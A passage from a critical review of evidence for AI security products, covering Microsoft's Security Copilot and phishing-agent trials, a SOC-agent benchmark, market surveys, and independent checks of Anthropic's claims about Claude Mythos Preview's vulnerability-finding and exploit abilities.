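- **Script analysis:** answer questions about what the attacker's scripts did.
- **Incident report:** answer questions about the facts of the incident.
- **Guided response:** answer questions about how to repair the damage.
- **Incident summary:** write a short account of the attack.

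The first three tasks were multiple choice, with five points each. For the summaries, Microsoft's security experts listed 15 key facts, and a language model counted how many of them each summary contained. These were the average scores:

| Task | Novices without Copilot | Novices with Copilot | Professionals without Copilot | Professionals with Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script analysis (of 5) | 2.87 | 3.84 | 3.54 | 3.97 |
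| Incident report (of 5) | 2.88 | 3.59 | 3.15 | 3.13 |
| Guided response (of 5) | 2.70 | 3.87 | 2.95 | 2.97 |
| Multiple choice overall (of 15) | 7.15 | 9.67 | 9.07 | 9.74 |
| Key facts in summary (of 15) | 5.89 | 10.61 | 4.67 | 6.95 |

(The three task averages add up to more than the overall scores. Edelman and colleagues don't explain this, though they may have excluded different people from different rows.)

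Microsoft first announced that novices using Copilot were 44% more accurate and 26% faster, as reported in Windows Central's *Microsoft's Security Copilot is helping cyber responders be 73% more accurate*. In the January 2024 paper, the speed gain is still 26%, but the accuracy gain is 35%. Edelman and colleagues explain in a footnote that they had changed their rules for excluding participants and improved the questions used to grade the essays.

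Professionals gained much less. They were 7% more accurate on the multiple-choice questions, and nearly all of that gain came from script analysis. Copilot made no detectable difference to their accuracy on the other two tasks. The professionals were 23% faster overall but 26% slower at guided response. The researchers attributed the slowdown to Copilot often taking more than 20 seconds to open during a short task.

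The speed figures are adjusted for accuracy. Many novices without Copilot seem to have given up and guessed, which is quick, so Edelman and colleagues estimated how long the control group would have needed to match the Copilot group's accuracy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that novices without Copilot take 40 minutes and would need 50 to score as well as Copilot users, who take 37. Copilot users are then 26% faster on the adjusted measure and about 8% faster in actual time. The adjustment is reasonable, since a quick wrong answer is worth little, but it assumes that people without Copilot would have scored better with more time.

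### What random assignment can and cannot establish

Microsoft assigned Copilot at random, which leaves differences between the groups to luck. If it had instead compared customers who use Copilot with customers who don't, the users might have done better because they were more skilled or better funded. If Copilot had no effect, luck would produce a gap in overall accuracy at least as large as the one observed about 4% of the time for the professionals and almost never for the novices. Copilot therefore very probably helped these people with these tasks.

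Whether Copilot would help as much with a SOC's ordinary work depends on how well the tasks represent that work. Edelman and colleagues acknowledged that "our tasks are closely linked to Copilot's capabilities" and that real tasks would match them less closely. For example, Copilot has a button for explaining scripts, so it is well suited to a question about what a given script does. In a real investigation, the analyst first has to work out that the script matters. The professionals also had to work without their usual tools, which may have made Copilot look more useful than it would be in their normal work.

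The trials also had no live attacker, and every participant knew an attack had taken place. The results therefore can't show whether Copilot helps analysts notice an attack among thousands of harmless events, or how often it describes harmless activity as an attack.

The grading of the summaries is another weakness. Participants could paste in Copilot's summary, and the language model that graded it had no instruction to check for unsupported statements, so a summary with ten true facts and three invented ones would score ten. The researchers disclosed this, but it matters because language models are known to invent details. Banstola and colleagues cite a study by Kramer and others of 50 real incidents, in which summaries written entirely by a language model often left out critical details or introduced errors.

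The summary scores also don't increase with expertise. Without Copilot, novices included more key facts than professionals did, perhaps because experienced analysts write shorter summaries. Microsoft's claim that professionals with Copilot wrote summaries with 49% more facts is accurate, but it is weak evidence that the summaries were more useful.

A related Microsoft trial, Bono and Xu's (2024) *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators*, shows a similar pattern among 182 freelancers recruited to solve login and device problems. Copilot users included 146% more relevant facts in their written answers, which a language model again graded. But they scored only 12% higher on multiple-choice questions, a difference that chance could explain. Bono and Xu explain the gap by saying that Copilot helps most when people must gather information from many places. Copilot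 users could also paste its text into their written answers, and both explanations could be true. The trial was stricter than it had to be in one respect, because the control group could use other AI tools, and a quarter of them did.

Novices with Copilot estimated that it had saved them 38 minutes on average, but the control group took only 5 minutes longer. Edelman and colleagues acknowledged that users "sharply overestimated the time savings", though some may have been estimating how much longer they would have needed to do equally well without it. Surveys of how much time analysts think AI saves them may have the same problem.

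### The Phishing Triage Agent

James Bono, a Microsoft employee who co-authored both Copilot papers, later tested a product that makes decisions. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports that analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute of their time, and that their verdicts were 77% more accurate.

Bono started with 93 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious, of which experts judged 11 malicious and 82 harmless. He recruited 167 outside security analysts, gave each a queue of 25 emails and divided them at random into three groups. The control group saw its emails in random order. The "aware" group saw the emails the agent had classified as malicious first, along with the agent's verdicts and reasons. The "blind" group saw its emails sorted the same way, with no mention of AI.

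The agent judged all 93 emails correctly, so Bono invented mistakes to see how people respond to them, for example by attaching a plausible "not malicious" explanation to a malicious email. Each queue contained one harmless email wrongly flagged and one malicious email wrongly cleared. With these errors, the agent's precision and recall were both 80%, which Bono says is close to Microsoft's internal measurements on large samples.

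The aware group judged all 25 emails. Bono then calculated what would have happened if the agent had closed those it considered harmless, as the product does, and the analysts had seen only the rest. The headline figure assumes that the agent makes no mistakes:

| Share of emails that are malicious | Agent's precision and recall | Malicious emails found per minute, compared with control group |
|---|---|---|
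| 12% | 100% | 6.5 times |
| 12% | 80% | 5.0 times |
| 20% | 100% | 4.0 times |
| 20% | 80% | 3.1 times |

Since 12% was the real share in Microsoft's sample and 80% is close to the agent's usual accuracy, 5.0 is a fairer estimate for Microsoft than 6.5. The perfect score on the original emails is also weak evidence of perfect recall. Only 11 of those emails were malicious, and an agent that catches all 11 could have a true recall as low as 76% at the 95% confidence level.

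Bono attributes 83% of the gain to removing harmless emails from the queue and 17% to the agent's verdicts and explanations. At a base rate of 12%, an analyst reading an unsorted queue finds one malicious email in about every eight or nine. If a perfect agent removes the harmless emails, every email the analyst opens is malicious, which alone could raise the number found per minute about eightfold. The actual gain was smaller, partly because analysts spent longer on malicious emails when they had the agent's help.

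The 77% is the improvement in F1 score, which combines precision and recall, and it assumes the agent makes no errors. Under that assumption, analysts see only malicious emails, so they cannot raise a false alarm. With an agent at 80%, the improvement falls to 48%.

A SOC manager would also want to know whether using an agent lets more attacks through. Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, 118 of them malicious. The control group caught 79% of malicious emails, so unaided analysts would find about 93 after reading all 1,000. An agent with 80% precision and recall would pass on 118 emails, about 94 of them malicious, and the analysts would confirm about 83. They would find about ten fewer malicious emails while reading roughly an eighth of the total.

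Bono concludes that the agent raised productivity without reducing protection, because the fall in recall, about 4 percentage points after adjusting for analysts' experience, was not statistically significant. But a trial of this size can easily miss a real fall of a few points, and 4 points exceeds the 3-point margin that Bono gave as an example of an acceptable change. Recall also cannot exceed 80% if an agent closes a fifth of malicious emails, however good the analysts are.

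The agent's mistakes affected people's judgement too. When the agent wrongly cleared a malicious email, 46% of the aware group missed it, compared with 17% of the control group. Analysts were more sceptical when the agent flagged an email, and confirmed its false alarms only slightly more often than the control group. Bono argues that having people review emails the agent has cleared is of little use, since they mostly agree with it. Skipping that review saves time, but it removes the main opportunity to discover what the agent misses. Marty saw the same risk in products that promise a quieter SOC.

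The tradeoff may still be worthwhile. As Bono points out, companies may have found too few attacks among reported emails to justify having their few analysts read them. For a company that leaves most reported emails unread, an agent that finds 80% of the malicious ones would be a large improvement.

### How the results changed in sales material

By March 2026 several of these qualifications had disappeared. In a blog post for that month's RSA Conference, Microsoft (2026) wrote that "independent randomized controlled studies" supported the Phishing Triage Agent. The company said users triaged alerts up to 78% faster, gave 77% more accurate verdicts and "identified 6.5 times more malicious emails".

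The post doesn't name the studies, but 77% and 6.5 are Bono's figures. If they come from his trial, "independent" is wrong, because a Microsoft employee designed the trial, ran it and wrote it up. The 78% doesn't appear in his paper. The last claim is also impossible as written, because Microsoft left out "per analyst minute". Unaided analysts caught 79% of the malicious emails in the trial, so nobody could have caught 6.5 times as many.

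Microsoft's undated flyer *Speed, Accuracy and Sentiment Gains you can get with Copilot* calls the results for the 147 professionals "astounding". It lists the tasks on which Copilot users were faster but omits the one on which they were slower.

Microsoft's sales e-book *Delivering a Unified, AI-First Defense* includes weaker evidence alongside the trials. It advertises a reduction of up to 75% in "breach-related cost exposure". According to a footnote, this is a projection for a "fictional, composite organization", a retailer with 10,000 employees and $5 billion in annual revenue. Microsoft commissioned the underlying study of Microsoft Defender from Forrester Consulting, which interviewed customers about their experiences. Nobody compared breaches at companies with and without the product. Microsoft is candid in the footnote, but a reader who sees only the large "75%" could mistake a financial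 model for a measurement.

The e-book also says that SOC teams resolved incidents 30% faster three months after adopting Copilot. That figure comes from live operations, which addresses one weakness of the trials. But without random assignment, it is hard to separate Copilot's effect from that of other changes the teams made in the same months, such as hiring staff.

Buyers are still better placed than they were with Cylance, which had not published the full test criteria for its 99.7% figure. Microsoft's researchers published the control group's scores, the agent's invented errors and the task that went badly, so readers can check Microsoft's advertising against its own papers and find the exaggerations. The researchers also specified most parts of a testable claim, including the task, the comparison and the measure, but not the product version. Microsoft didn't say in advance what result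 would make it withdraw a claim.

An independent trial would be stronger evidence because someone with no stake in the product might choose harder tasks, check summaries for false statements and publish a disappointing result as readily as a good one. A seller that runs several trials can choose to publish only the successful ones. There is no sign that Microsoft did this, but outsiders could rule it out only if the company announced each trial before running it.

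### Tests by outsiders

Researchers outside the security vendors have mostly tested agents they built themselves. Banstola and colleagues spent 14 months in a university's security operations center, where two of them worked as analysts. For the last four months, they let other experienced analysts use their agent. Analysts reused its output in their final reports in more than 90% of cases, and the heaviest users saved an estimated 30% to 50% of their time per alert.

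This study covered real work on live alerts, which Microsoft's trials did not. But analysts chose whether to use the agent, so the heaviest users were probably the people it suited best. The researchers also compared users' times with the analysts' own estimates of how long manual work took. Reuse doesn't prove accuracy either, since an analyst can copy a wrong finding into a report. Banstola and colleagues thought analysts adopted the agent mainly because its evidence was easy to check. They also complained that there is "little documentation beyond marketing materials" on how commercial assistants work.

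Benchmarks give different agents the same problems. CyberSOCEval, from Meta and the security vendor CrowdStrike, tests malware analysis and reasoning about reports on attackers. ExCyTIn-Bench, from a team led by Microsoft researchers, has agents search security logs to answer questions about an attack. Companies that sell security products helped build both. A vendor's public benchmark is more useful than a private one because competitors can run and criticise it, but the vendor still chooses which skills to test.

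Neither benchmark tests the most important decision an AI SOC agent makes, whether to close an alert or escalate it to a person. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this called ALERT-BENCH. The researchers work at two American universities and at Google, which sells a SIEM. They replayed four days of recorded activity through a SIEM and gave agents 1,247 of the resulting alerts, 225 of them caused by an attack. For each alert, the agent had to decide what to search for and then whether to close or escalate the alert.

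They first tried five common ways of organising an agent, all using the same language model. The best missed 40% of the attack alerts and the worst missed 70%. Their records of the agents' searches show some of the reasons:

- When a search returned nothing, the agents often took this as a sign that the alert was harmless. In such cases, four of the five closed at least 88% of the attack alerts. An empty result may only mean that the agent searched in the wrong place.
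- Asking an agent to review its own decision made matters worse. One design corrected 16 mistakes this way but turned 79 correct decisions into wrong ones.
- The agents searched no more thoroughly before closing an alert than before escalating it, although a wrongly closed alert is the more dangerous mistake.

The researchers then designed an agent to fix these problems. One part proposes a decision, a second challenges that decision, and a third judges between them and requires stronger evidence for closing an alert. The agent missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and escalated about 11 of the 1,022 harmless ones.

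That is a large improvement with the same language model, so a poor result for one agent is weak evidence of what a better design could do. But the test was easier than it looks. Two SIEM rules about web server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A filter that escalated every alert from those two rules and closed the rest would have missed 2.2% of the attacks and raised no false alarms, beating the new agent. The filter's success shows how little the attacks varied, although nobody would know in advance to use it. The researchers also designed their agent after studying failures on the same alerts, so it needs to be tested on attacks that weren't used to design it.

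The base rate also favored the agent, because 18% of the alerts came from an attack. If one alert in 1,000 did, the same error rates would give a precision of about 8%. The agent would still reduce 1,000 alerts to about 12, which a SOC would welcome if the agent's recall did not drop.

Tsegai and colleagues did not test any commercial products, so the 40% figure does not estimate how much commercial agents miss. It does show that giving a capable language model access to a SIEM is not enough, and that buyers need to know how much a vendor's agent misses as well as how much time it saves.

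### The market in 2026

Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Security Operations*, published in June 2026, placed AI SOC agents at the "peak of inflated expectations", according to Dropzone AI's *Our Take on the 2026 Gartner Hype Cycle for Security Operations* (2026). Gartner lists Dropzone AI as an example vendor in that category. Gartner estimated that agents had reached only 1% to 5% of their market. It put assistants, its term for copilots, at 20% to 50% and sliding into the "trough of disillusionment". Vendors' summaries of Gartner need checking because they can conflict. Dropzone AI says agents were still at the first stage in 2025, while Cynet's *Gartner Hype Cycle 2025* says they were already at the peak.

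Gartner analysts warned in an October 2025 research note, reprinted by the vendor Sangfor, that the agents' "claimed benefits are mostly unproven". They based the note on conversations with organisations considering or evaluating agents, and on vendors' demonstrations and customer case studies. The note is an informed opinion about the market and contains no measurements of how well the products detect attacks.

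Estimates of how many SOCs use agents vary widely, partly because the term is used loosely. Kelly (2026), in *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*, reports a Dropzone AI survey in which 39% of respondents said they used AI for autonomous investigations. That is hard to reconcile with Gartner's estimate of 1% to 5%, unless many respondents were counting features of products they already owned. Gartner noted that many features sold as "AI agents" are assistants, and warned buyers about this "agent washing", a new case of category relabelling. Crowley (2026), in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, found that 79% of 444 respondents used AI or machine learning tools, but only 36% had made them a defined part of the SOC's work.

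Two surveys of the benefits also produced very different figures. Rapid7's *AI is Working in the SOC* (2026) describes a survey that the vendor commissioned, in which 97% of 500 security professionals reported positive outcomes. An article in The Hacker News (2026), which promotes another vendor's agent as the remedy, cites a survey of about 200 SOCs in which 10% said AI had delivered excellent value, 19% said good value, and 71% reported "some value" or none. The two surveys may not disagree much, since a person who has gained "some value" could also report a positive outcome. Neither measured how many attacks the SOCs caught.

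The headline of Help Net Security's *Gartner* (2026), an article sponsored by the vendor Prophet Security, omits an important condition from Gartner's most quoted forecast. It says that 70% of SOCs will pilot AI agents and "only 15% will see results". According to the article's text, Gartner predicts that by 2028, 70% of large SOCs will pilot agents, but only 15% will achieve measurable improvements "without structured evaluation". Gartner was therefore not predicting that 85% would fail whatever they did. The forecast would be hard to test, because a SOC that doesn't evaluate its agent properly can't reliably tell whether the agent improved anything. The forecast also suits Prophet Security, which offers the Gartner report to potential customers on its website, in *Not Every AI SOC Agent Delivers on the Promise*.

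Gartner's advice to evaluate agents is sound, but checking a sample of closed alerts is not enough. If an agent closes 10,000 alerts a month and analysts find no attacks in a random sample of 300, as many as 100 of the closed alerts (1%) could still be real attacks. A SOC would learn more from staging attacks, as it would with UEBA. If the agent escalates the alerts from all 60 attacks in a varied test set, it probably misses fewer than 5% of similar attacks.

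## Claude Mythos: a developer's claim about hacking ability and the checks that followed

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview, a new language model, had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. It said it would not release the model to the public because attackers could use it too. Most people therefore could not test the model themselves, whereas customers who doubted Microsoft's advertising could buy its agent and try it. Over the next seven months, a government institute, software maintainers and a security company checked parts of Anthropic's claim.

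### What Anthropic claimed and what outsiders could check

On 7 April, Anthropic's researchers published *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). They said the model had found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's maintainers, in every major operating system and every major web browser. They also said they were reporting "thousands of additional high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities" to maintainers.

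Anthropic also claimed a sudden improvement in writing exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to attack a system. It tested its models on a set of Firefox flaws that Mozilla had already patched. The earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. The test left out some of Firefox's protections, so these exploits would not have been enough to take over a real user's computer.

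Anthropic gave the model to about 50 partners through Project Glasswing so they could fix important software before attackers had similar tools.

Outsiders could check very little of this on the day. More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so describing them would have helped attackers. Outsiders could examine a few that had been fixed, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg. These flaws were real, and many skilled people had missed them. But Anthropic had picked the examples, and it said the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to exploit. A handful of examples could not confirm a claim about thousands of flaws, just as eight discovered intrusions could not establish a UEBA product's recall.

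### How a hash commitment works

Anthropic acknowledged that its secrecy made some claims hard to verify, and it offered a partial remedy called a hash commitment. A hash is the same kind of short fingerprint that antivirus products use to recognise known files. The commitment works like this:

1. Anthropic writes a document that describes a flaw, and keeps it secret.
2. It runs the document through SHA-3, a public formula that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters.
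3. It publishes the string. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string to the document, so attackers learn nothing useful.
4. Once the maintainers have had time to fix the flaw, Anthropic publishes the document.
5. Anyone can run the document through SHA-3 and compare the result with the published string. A match shows that this is the same document, because nobody knows how to produce two different documents with the same SHA-3 hash.

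A match proves that Anthropic had that exact file when it published the hash. Until Anthropic reveals the file, the hash doesn't show what it contains, and Carlini and colleagues noted that the files "could be empty". After the file is revealed, readers still have to judge whether the flaw is serious and whether the model found it without help.

The April post listed 15 hashes covering about a dozen items, because some items had one hash for a report and another for its exploit. Even if all 15 checked out, they would be weak evidence for thousands of flaws. Their main value is that Anthropic cannot drop an item unnoticed, since a hash without a matching document stays visible on the page.

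Anthropic promised to replace each hash with its document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the affected party. For a flaw reported on 7 April, the deadline was 20 August. In mid-July the post still showed only hashes, but the deadlines for flaws reported that spring had not yet passed. It is unclear whether Anthropic met those deadlines.

The evidence is better for a second, much larger set of commitments. In May Anthropic opened a public ledger with a hash for each finding that it had reported or planned to report. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that when the disclosure period for a flaw ends, the company names the project and publishes the document behind the hash. It has done this for some findings, and readers can download those documents and check them against the hashes. By 2 November, Anthropic's disclosure dashboard listed about 95 public records in the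 CVE catalogue, the standard list of known software vulnerabilities, for flaws in widely used software, including OpenSSL, PostgreSQL and the Linux kernel.

The dates in the ledger are less reliable than the hashes. Anthropic (2026) takes each "date committed" from its own records and says it can be earlier than the day the hash was computed or first appeared. A hash proves possession only from the day outsiders could see it, which matters because Anthropic has updated the ledger in large, infrequent batches.

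### Severity, smaller models and "trust us"

Anthropic's claim that the model had found "thousands" of serious flaws rested on an extrapolation. By April, security contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports. Their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues reasoned that if the remaining findings held up equally well, the model had found over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more of high severity.

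A random sample of 198 reports would be large enough to make the 89% accurate to within about four or five percentage points. But Anthropic did not say it chose the reports at random, and its procedure was to send the most severe findings to human reviewers. Anthropic also paid the reviewers, so this was a commissioned test.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update (2026), published six weeks later, reported a bigger check. By then the model had rated 6,202 findings in open-source software as high or critical, and reviewers, nearly all from six outside firms, had assessed 1,752 of them. They judged 90.6% to be real flaws but confirmed only 62.4% as high or critical. If that share held for all 6,202, the model would have found nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws. That would still justify the word "thousands", but the model's own count would be about 60% too high.

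In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier called the project a "fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He found something "fishy" in the data because the model had found so many flaws but maintainers had patched almost none of them. He also objected that Anthropic was withholding details and asking people to trust it.

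Other critics pointed to an experiment by AISLE, a security startup, which reported that some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. The software developer Karpiniec (2026), in *Mythos and Legends*, replied that much of the difficulty lay in isolating the faulty code first. Recognising a flaw in an isolated piece of code is far easier than finding it in a whole program, where almost all the code is harmless. If a program has 10,000 functions, and a small model flags the one dangerous function but also 5% of the others, someone would have to sift through about 500 false alarms to find it. AISLE's result is still relevant, because a patient attacker could run a cheap model on one small piece of code after another.

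In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and reached different conclusions about the model's ability to find flaws and its ability to exploit them. For exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and estimated that Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

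Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of high and critical vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. The model may have been much better than earlier ones, or people may have been looking much harder because Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage lay more in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better.

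On this point, Schneier agreed with Anthropic's own researchers more than he seemed to. Carlini and colleagues had written that the older Opus 4.6 also found serious flaws "almost everywhere we looked", and that the largest change was in exploits. Schneier's criticism does not address exploits, where the evidence for Mythos is strongest.

That evidence is not entirely independent, though. Much of the jump in Epoch AI's index comes from four benchmarks: ExploitBench, ExploitGym, SCONE-Bench and the UK AI Security Institute's attack simulations. Anthropic supported the development of the first two and created the third.

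### The AI Security Institute's tests

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, designed its own tests and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In one of the two kinds of test, called "capture-the-flag" challenges, a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time at the expert level, where no model had completed a task before April 2025.

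These challenges test one skill at a time, so AISI had also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A complete attack on it takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Opus 4.6, completed 16.

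In May a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to show that it was better at this task, since the earlier version's 3 successes fit a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and the newer version's 6 fit a rate from about 26% to 88%. A second simulation, Cooling Tower, gives more reason to think the newer version was more capable, because the earlier version never completed it and Epoch AI notes that the newer one did in 3 of 10 attempts.

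The difference between the two versions also explains an argument that had confused many people. Some commentators said Mythos was no better at hacking than GPT-5.5, which anyone could use. According to Epoch AI, that was roughly true of an early version that some testers had received, but the version that went to Anthropic's partners was much stronger. Both sides had test results to support them because neither had specified which version they meant.

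AISI acknowledged that its simulations had no active defenders, such as a SOC, lacked common defensive tools, and did not penalise a model for actions that would have set off alerts. It concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended company networks once someone had given it access, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The finding applies to many organisations, including small firms with no SIEM or endpoint product, but not to most of those that buy one.

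### Firefox, wolfSSL and curl

Software maintainers could check Anthropic's claim more directly than any benchmark could, because they know their own code and have to decide whether to change it. In spring 2026, three projects described their experience and reached very different conclusions.

| Project | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox, web browser | 271 vulnerabilities found and fixed in one release | As good as elite security researchers |
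| wolfSSL, encryption library | 8 new CVE records | As good as the hype "on our codebase" |
| curl, data transfer tool | 5 reported, 1 confirmed, of low severity | Hype was "primarily marketing" |

The Firefox result is the most impressive. Mozilla, which makes the browser, had used Opus 4.6 to find 22 security bugs in an earlier release. The rise from 22 to 271 with Mythos is hard to attribute to a slightly better model, as Karpiniec argued, though the two searches may also have differed in effort and method. Mozilla also said that Mythos found no new kinds of vulnerability. The 271 changes Mozilla made to its code matter more than the comparison, because a maintainer has little reason to make changes for imaginary flaws.

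wolfSSL's experience points the same way on a smaller scale. One of its flaws would have let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website's identity, so a fake banking site would have looked genuine. Billions of devices use the library, and its developers take security seriously.

*Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a test of the model on curl's code. Daniel Stenberg, the project's lead developer, accepted Anthropic's offer of access, waited for weeks and then received a report that someone else had produced with the model. It listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, curl's security team agreed that one was a vulnerability. Three of the others were false positives that described behaviour curl already documents, and the fifth was an ordinary bug. The report also explained about twenty other bugs, not classed as vulnerabilities,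 with hardly any mistakes.

Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos found better or more advanced problems than earlier tools. He was open to AI tools, and other AI scanners had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months. The easy problems were already gone when Mythos arrived, and Stenberg acknowledged that this made it unfair to compare the tools by how many problems they found.

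SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* says experts were divided over whether the result showed the limits of the model or the strength of curl. Karpiniec took the second view and made a testable prediction, which is rare in this debate. He thought there was "not much left to find" in curl, and told readers they could laugh at him in a few months if many vulnerabilities that Mythos had missed turned up.

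Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, announced that curl's October release would fix 22 vulnerabilities, one significant enough to bring the release forward. By November the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year. Some could be in code written after the May scan, but probably not all, so the scan seems to have missed a good deal. One scan by one person is a small sample of what a model can do. Still, a short list of findings from Mythos does not mean that a program is safe, any more than a lack of SIEM alerts means that nobody has broken in.

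In November, Anthropic sent curl a second batch of reports through its OSS Scanner, a service that examines open-source projects on request. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* reports 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The curl team confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one had the problem backwards, so its proposed fix would have created the flaw it warned about. Anthropic does not appear to say which model the service uses, so these figures may not reflect Mythos's performance.

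They do show how much the success rate depends on the definition of success. By curl's standard, 5 of the 45 claims (11%) were right, but 41 (91%) identified something that needed fixing. Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities.

### VulnCheck's September audit

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, which sells information about software vulnerabilities, has followed Project Glasswing since its launch. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Anthropic's headline total with its public ledger in September. Anthropic reported 26,153 findings, but the ledger contained only 2,736:

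| Status in the ledger | Findings |
|---|---|
| Reported to the maintainer, no fix recorded | 2,096 |
| Withdrawn | 245 |
| Fixed | 202 |
| Not yet reported | 191 |
| Duplicate | 2 |

Garrity stressed that maintainers had fixed only 0.8% of the findings. The arithmetic is correct, but the percentage is a poor measure of whether the findings were real, because Anthropic's total counts every "distinct crash or vulnerability hypothesis" that its models have produced, before anyone reviews it. Maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. They had fixed about 9% of the 2,298 findings in the ledger that Anthropic had reported and not withdrawn.

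An unfixed finding isn't necessarily false either. Volunteers maintain much open-source software, and Anthropic said some had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. The 9% therefore depends on both the quality of the reports and the maintainers' workload, and the ledger doesn't separate the two.

The number of fixes is also uncertain. Garrity noticed that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched findings when its ledger listed 202. A reporting delay may explain part of the gap, since Anthropic withholds details of a patched flaw while users install the update. Still, Garrity was right to complain that an outsider could not reconcile the two records.

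Garrity also questioned Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of reviewed findings were real, arguing that withdrawals and duplicates outnumbered fixes. But the number of fixes has no bearing on that percentage. The 247 withdrawn or duplicate entries made up 9% of the ledger. Even if all of them had been false alarms, 91% of the entries would remain. Many probably weren't, because Anthropic also marks an entry as withdrawn when it edits the details and creates a new hash.

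Garrity's comparison of severity ratings is harder to dismiss. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainer had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, and maintainers called 51.3% high or critical. In April Anthropic had reported that reviewers agreed with the model's severity 89% of the time. These numbers can all be right, because they come from different raters and different samples:

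- The April reviewers were contractors working for Anthropic. Maintainers know how people use their software, and may rate a flaw as minor because it affects a function that almost nobody turns on.
- Maintainers usually publish a rating only when they issue a security advisory, so Garrity's sample leaves out most of the ledger.
- Anthropic reports the findings it considers most serious first. Choosing the highest ratings also selects the ones that are too high by mistake, so a second rater will tend to give lower ones even if the first is accurate on average.

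For these reasons, 51.3% is no better an estimate for all 26,153 findings than 89% was. But the gap of 40 percentage points is too large to ignore, and it is consistent with Anthropic's own data. If Claude had also rated as serious nearly all the findings that maintainers rated serious, then maintainers confirmed about 56% of its high and critical ratings, compared with the 62% that Anthropic's reviewers had confirmed in May. Two groups with different interests therefore found that Claude's severity ratings were too high by a similar amount.

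The audit also shows that maintainers had patched 18 of the revealed flaws before Anthropic reported them. In an earlier case that VulnCheck described, AISLE found a flaw in OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report arrived. Other people and tools were evidently finding some of the same flaws, as Schneier would expect. The longer a finding waits for review, the more time attackers have to find the same flaw.

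### The ledger by November

Anthropic's latest figures are from 2 November. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a security mailing list, preserves an outside record of the first figures, so readers can follow the project over time.

| | May | September | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings before review | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | – | 5,087 |
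| Patched, according to the dashboard | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Fixed, according to the ledger | – | 202 | 217 |
| Reviewed findings judged real | 90.8% | 91.4% | 94.2% |

According to the dashboard, the share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% in May to 12% in November. But Anthropic's models are producing new findings far faster than people can deal with the old ones.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) presents the same period as a failure. The ledger gained only 15 fixes in two months, while Anthropic added almost 12,000 findings. Over the same period, the dashboard's count of patches rose by 208. VulnCheck had traced 442 CVE records to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger, which suggests that the ledger is well out of date. Poireault asked Anthropic about the analysis for *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds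 Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) but had received no answer by publication.

VulnCheck seems to have misread the ledger's 1,654 duplicates as evidence that other people had found the same flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. Anthropic defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of its own findings. Duplicates made up 23% of the ledger's 7,349 entries, so the headline total of 37,966 probably counts many flaws more than once. Anthropic has lowered some of its published totals because of duplicates, including the number of findings it had reported to maintainers.

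The rise to 94.2% is also less significant than it seems. Anthropic calls this figure the "true positive rate", which usually means recall, but it measures precision. It also counts as true positives flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. A model could therefore score 94% and still send maintainers many reports they don't need, as happened with curl's second batch. Recall remains unknown, as it did for UEBA.

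VulnCheck observed that attackers had used only two of the 442 flaws with CVE records, and took this as a sign that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. But Anthropic reported these flaws privately, so attackers would usually have learned of them only when a patch was available. If private reporting worked, we would expect few attacks.

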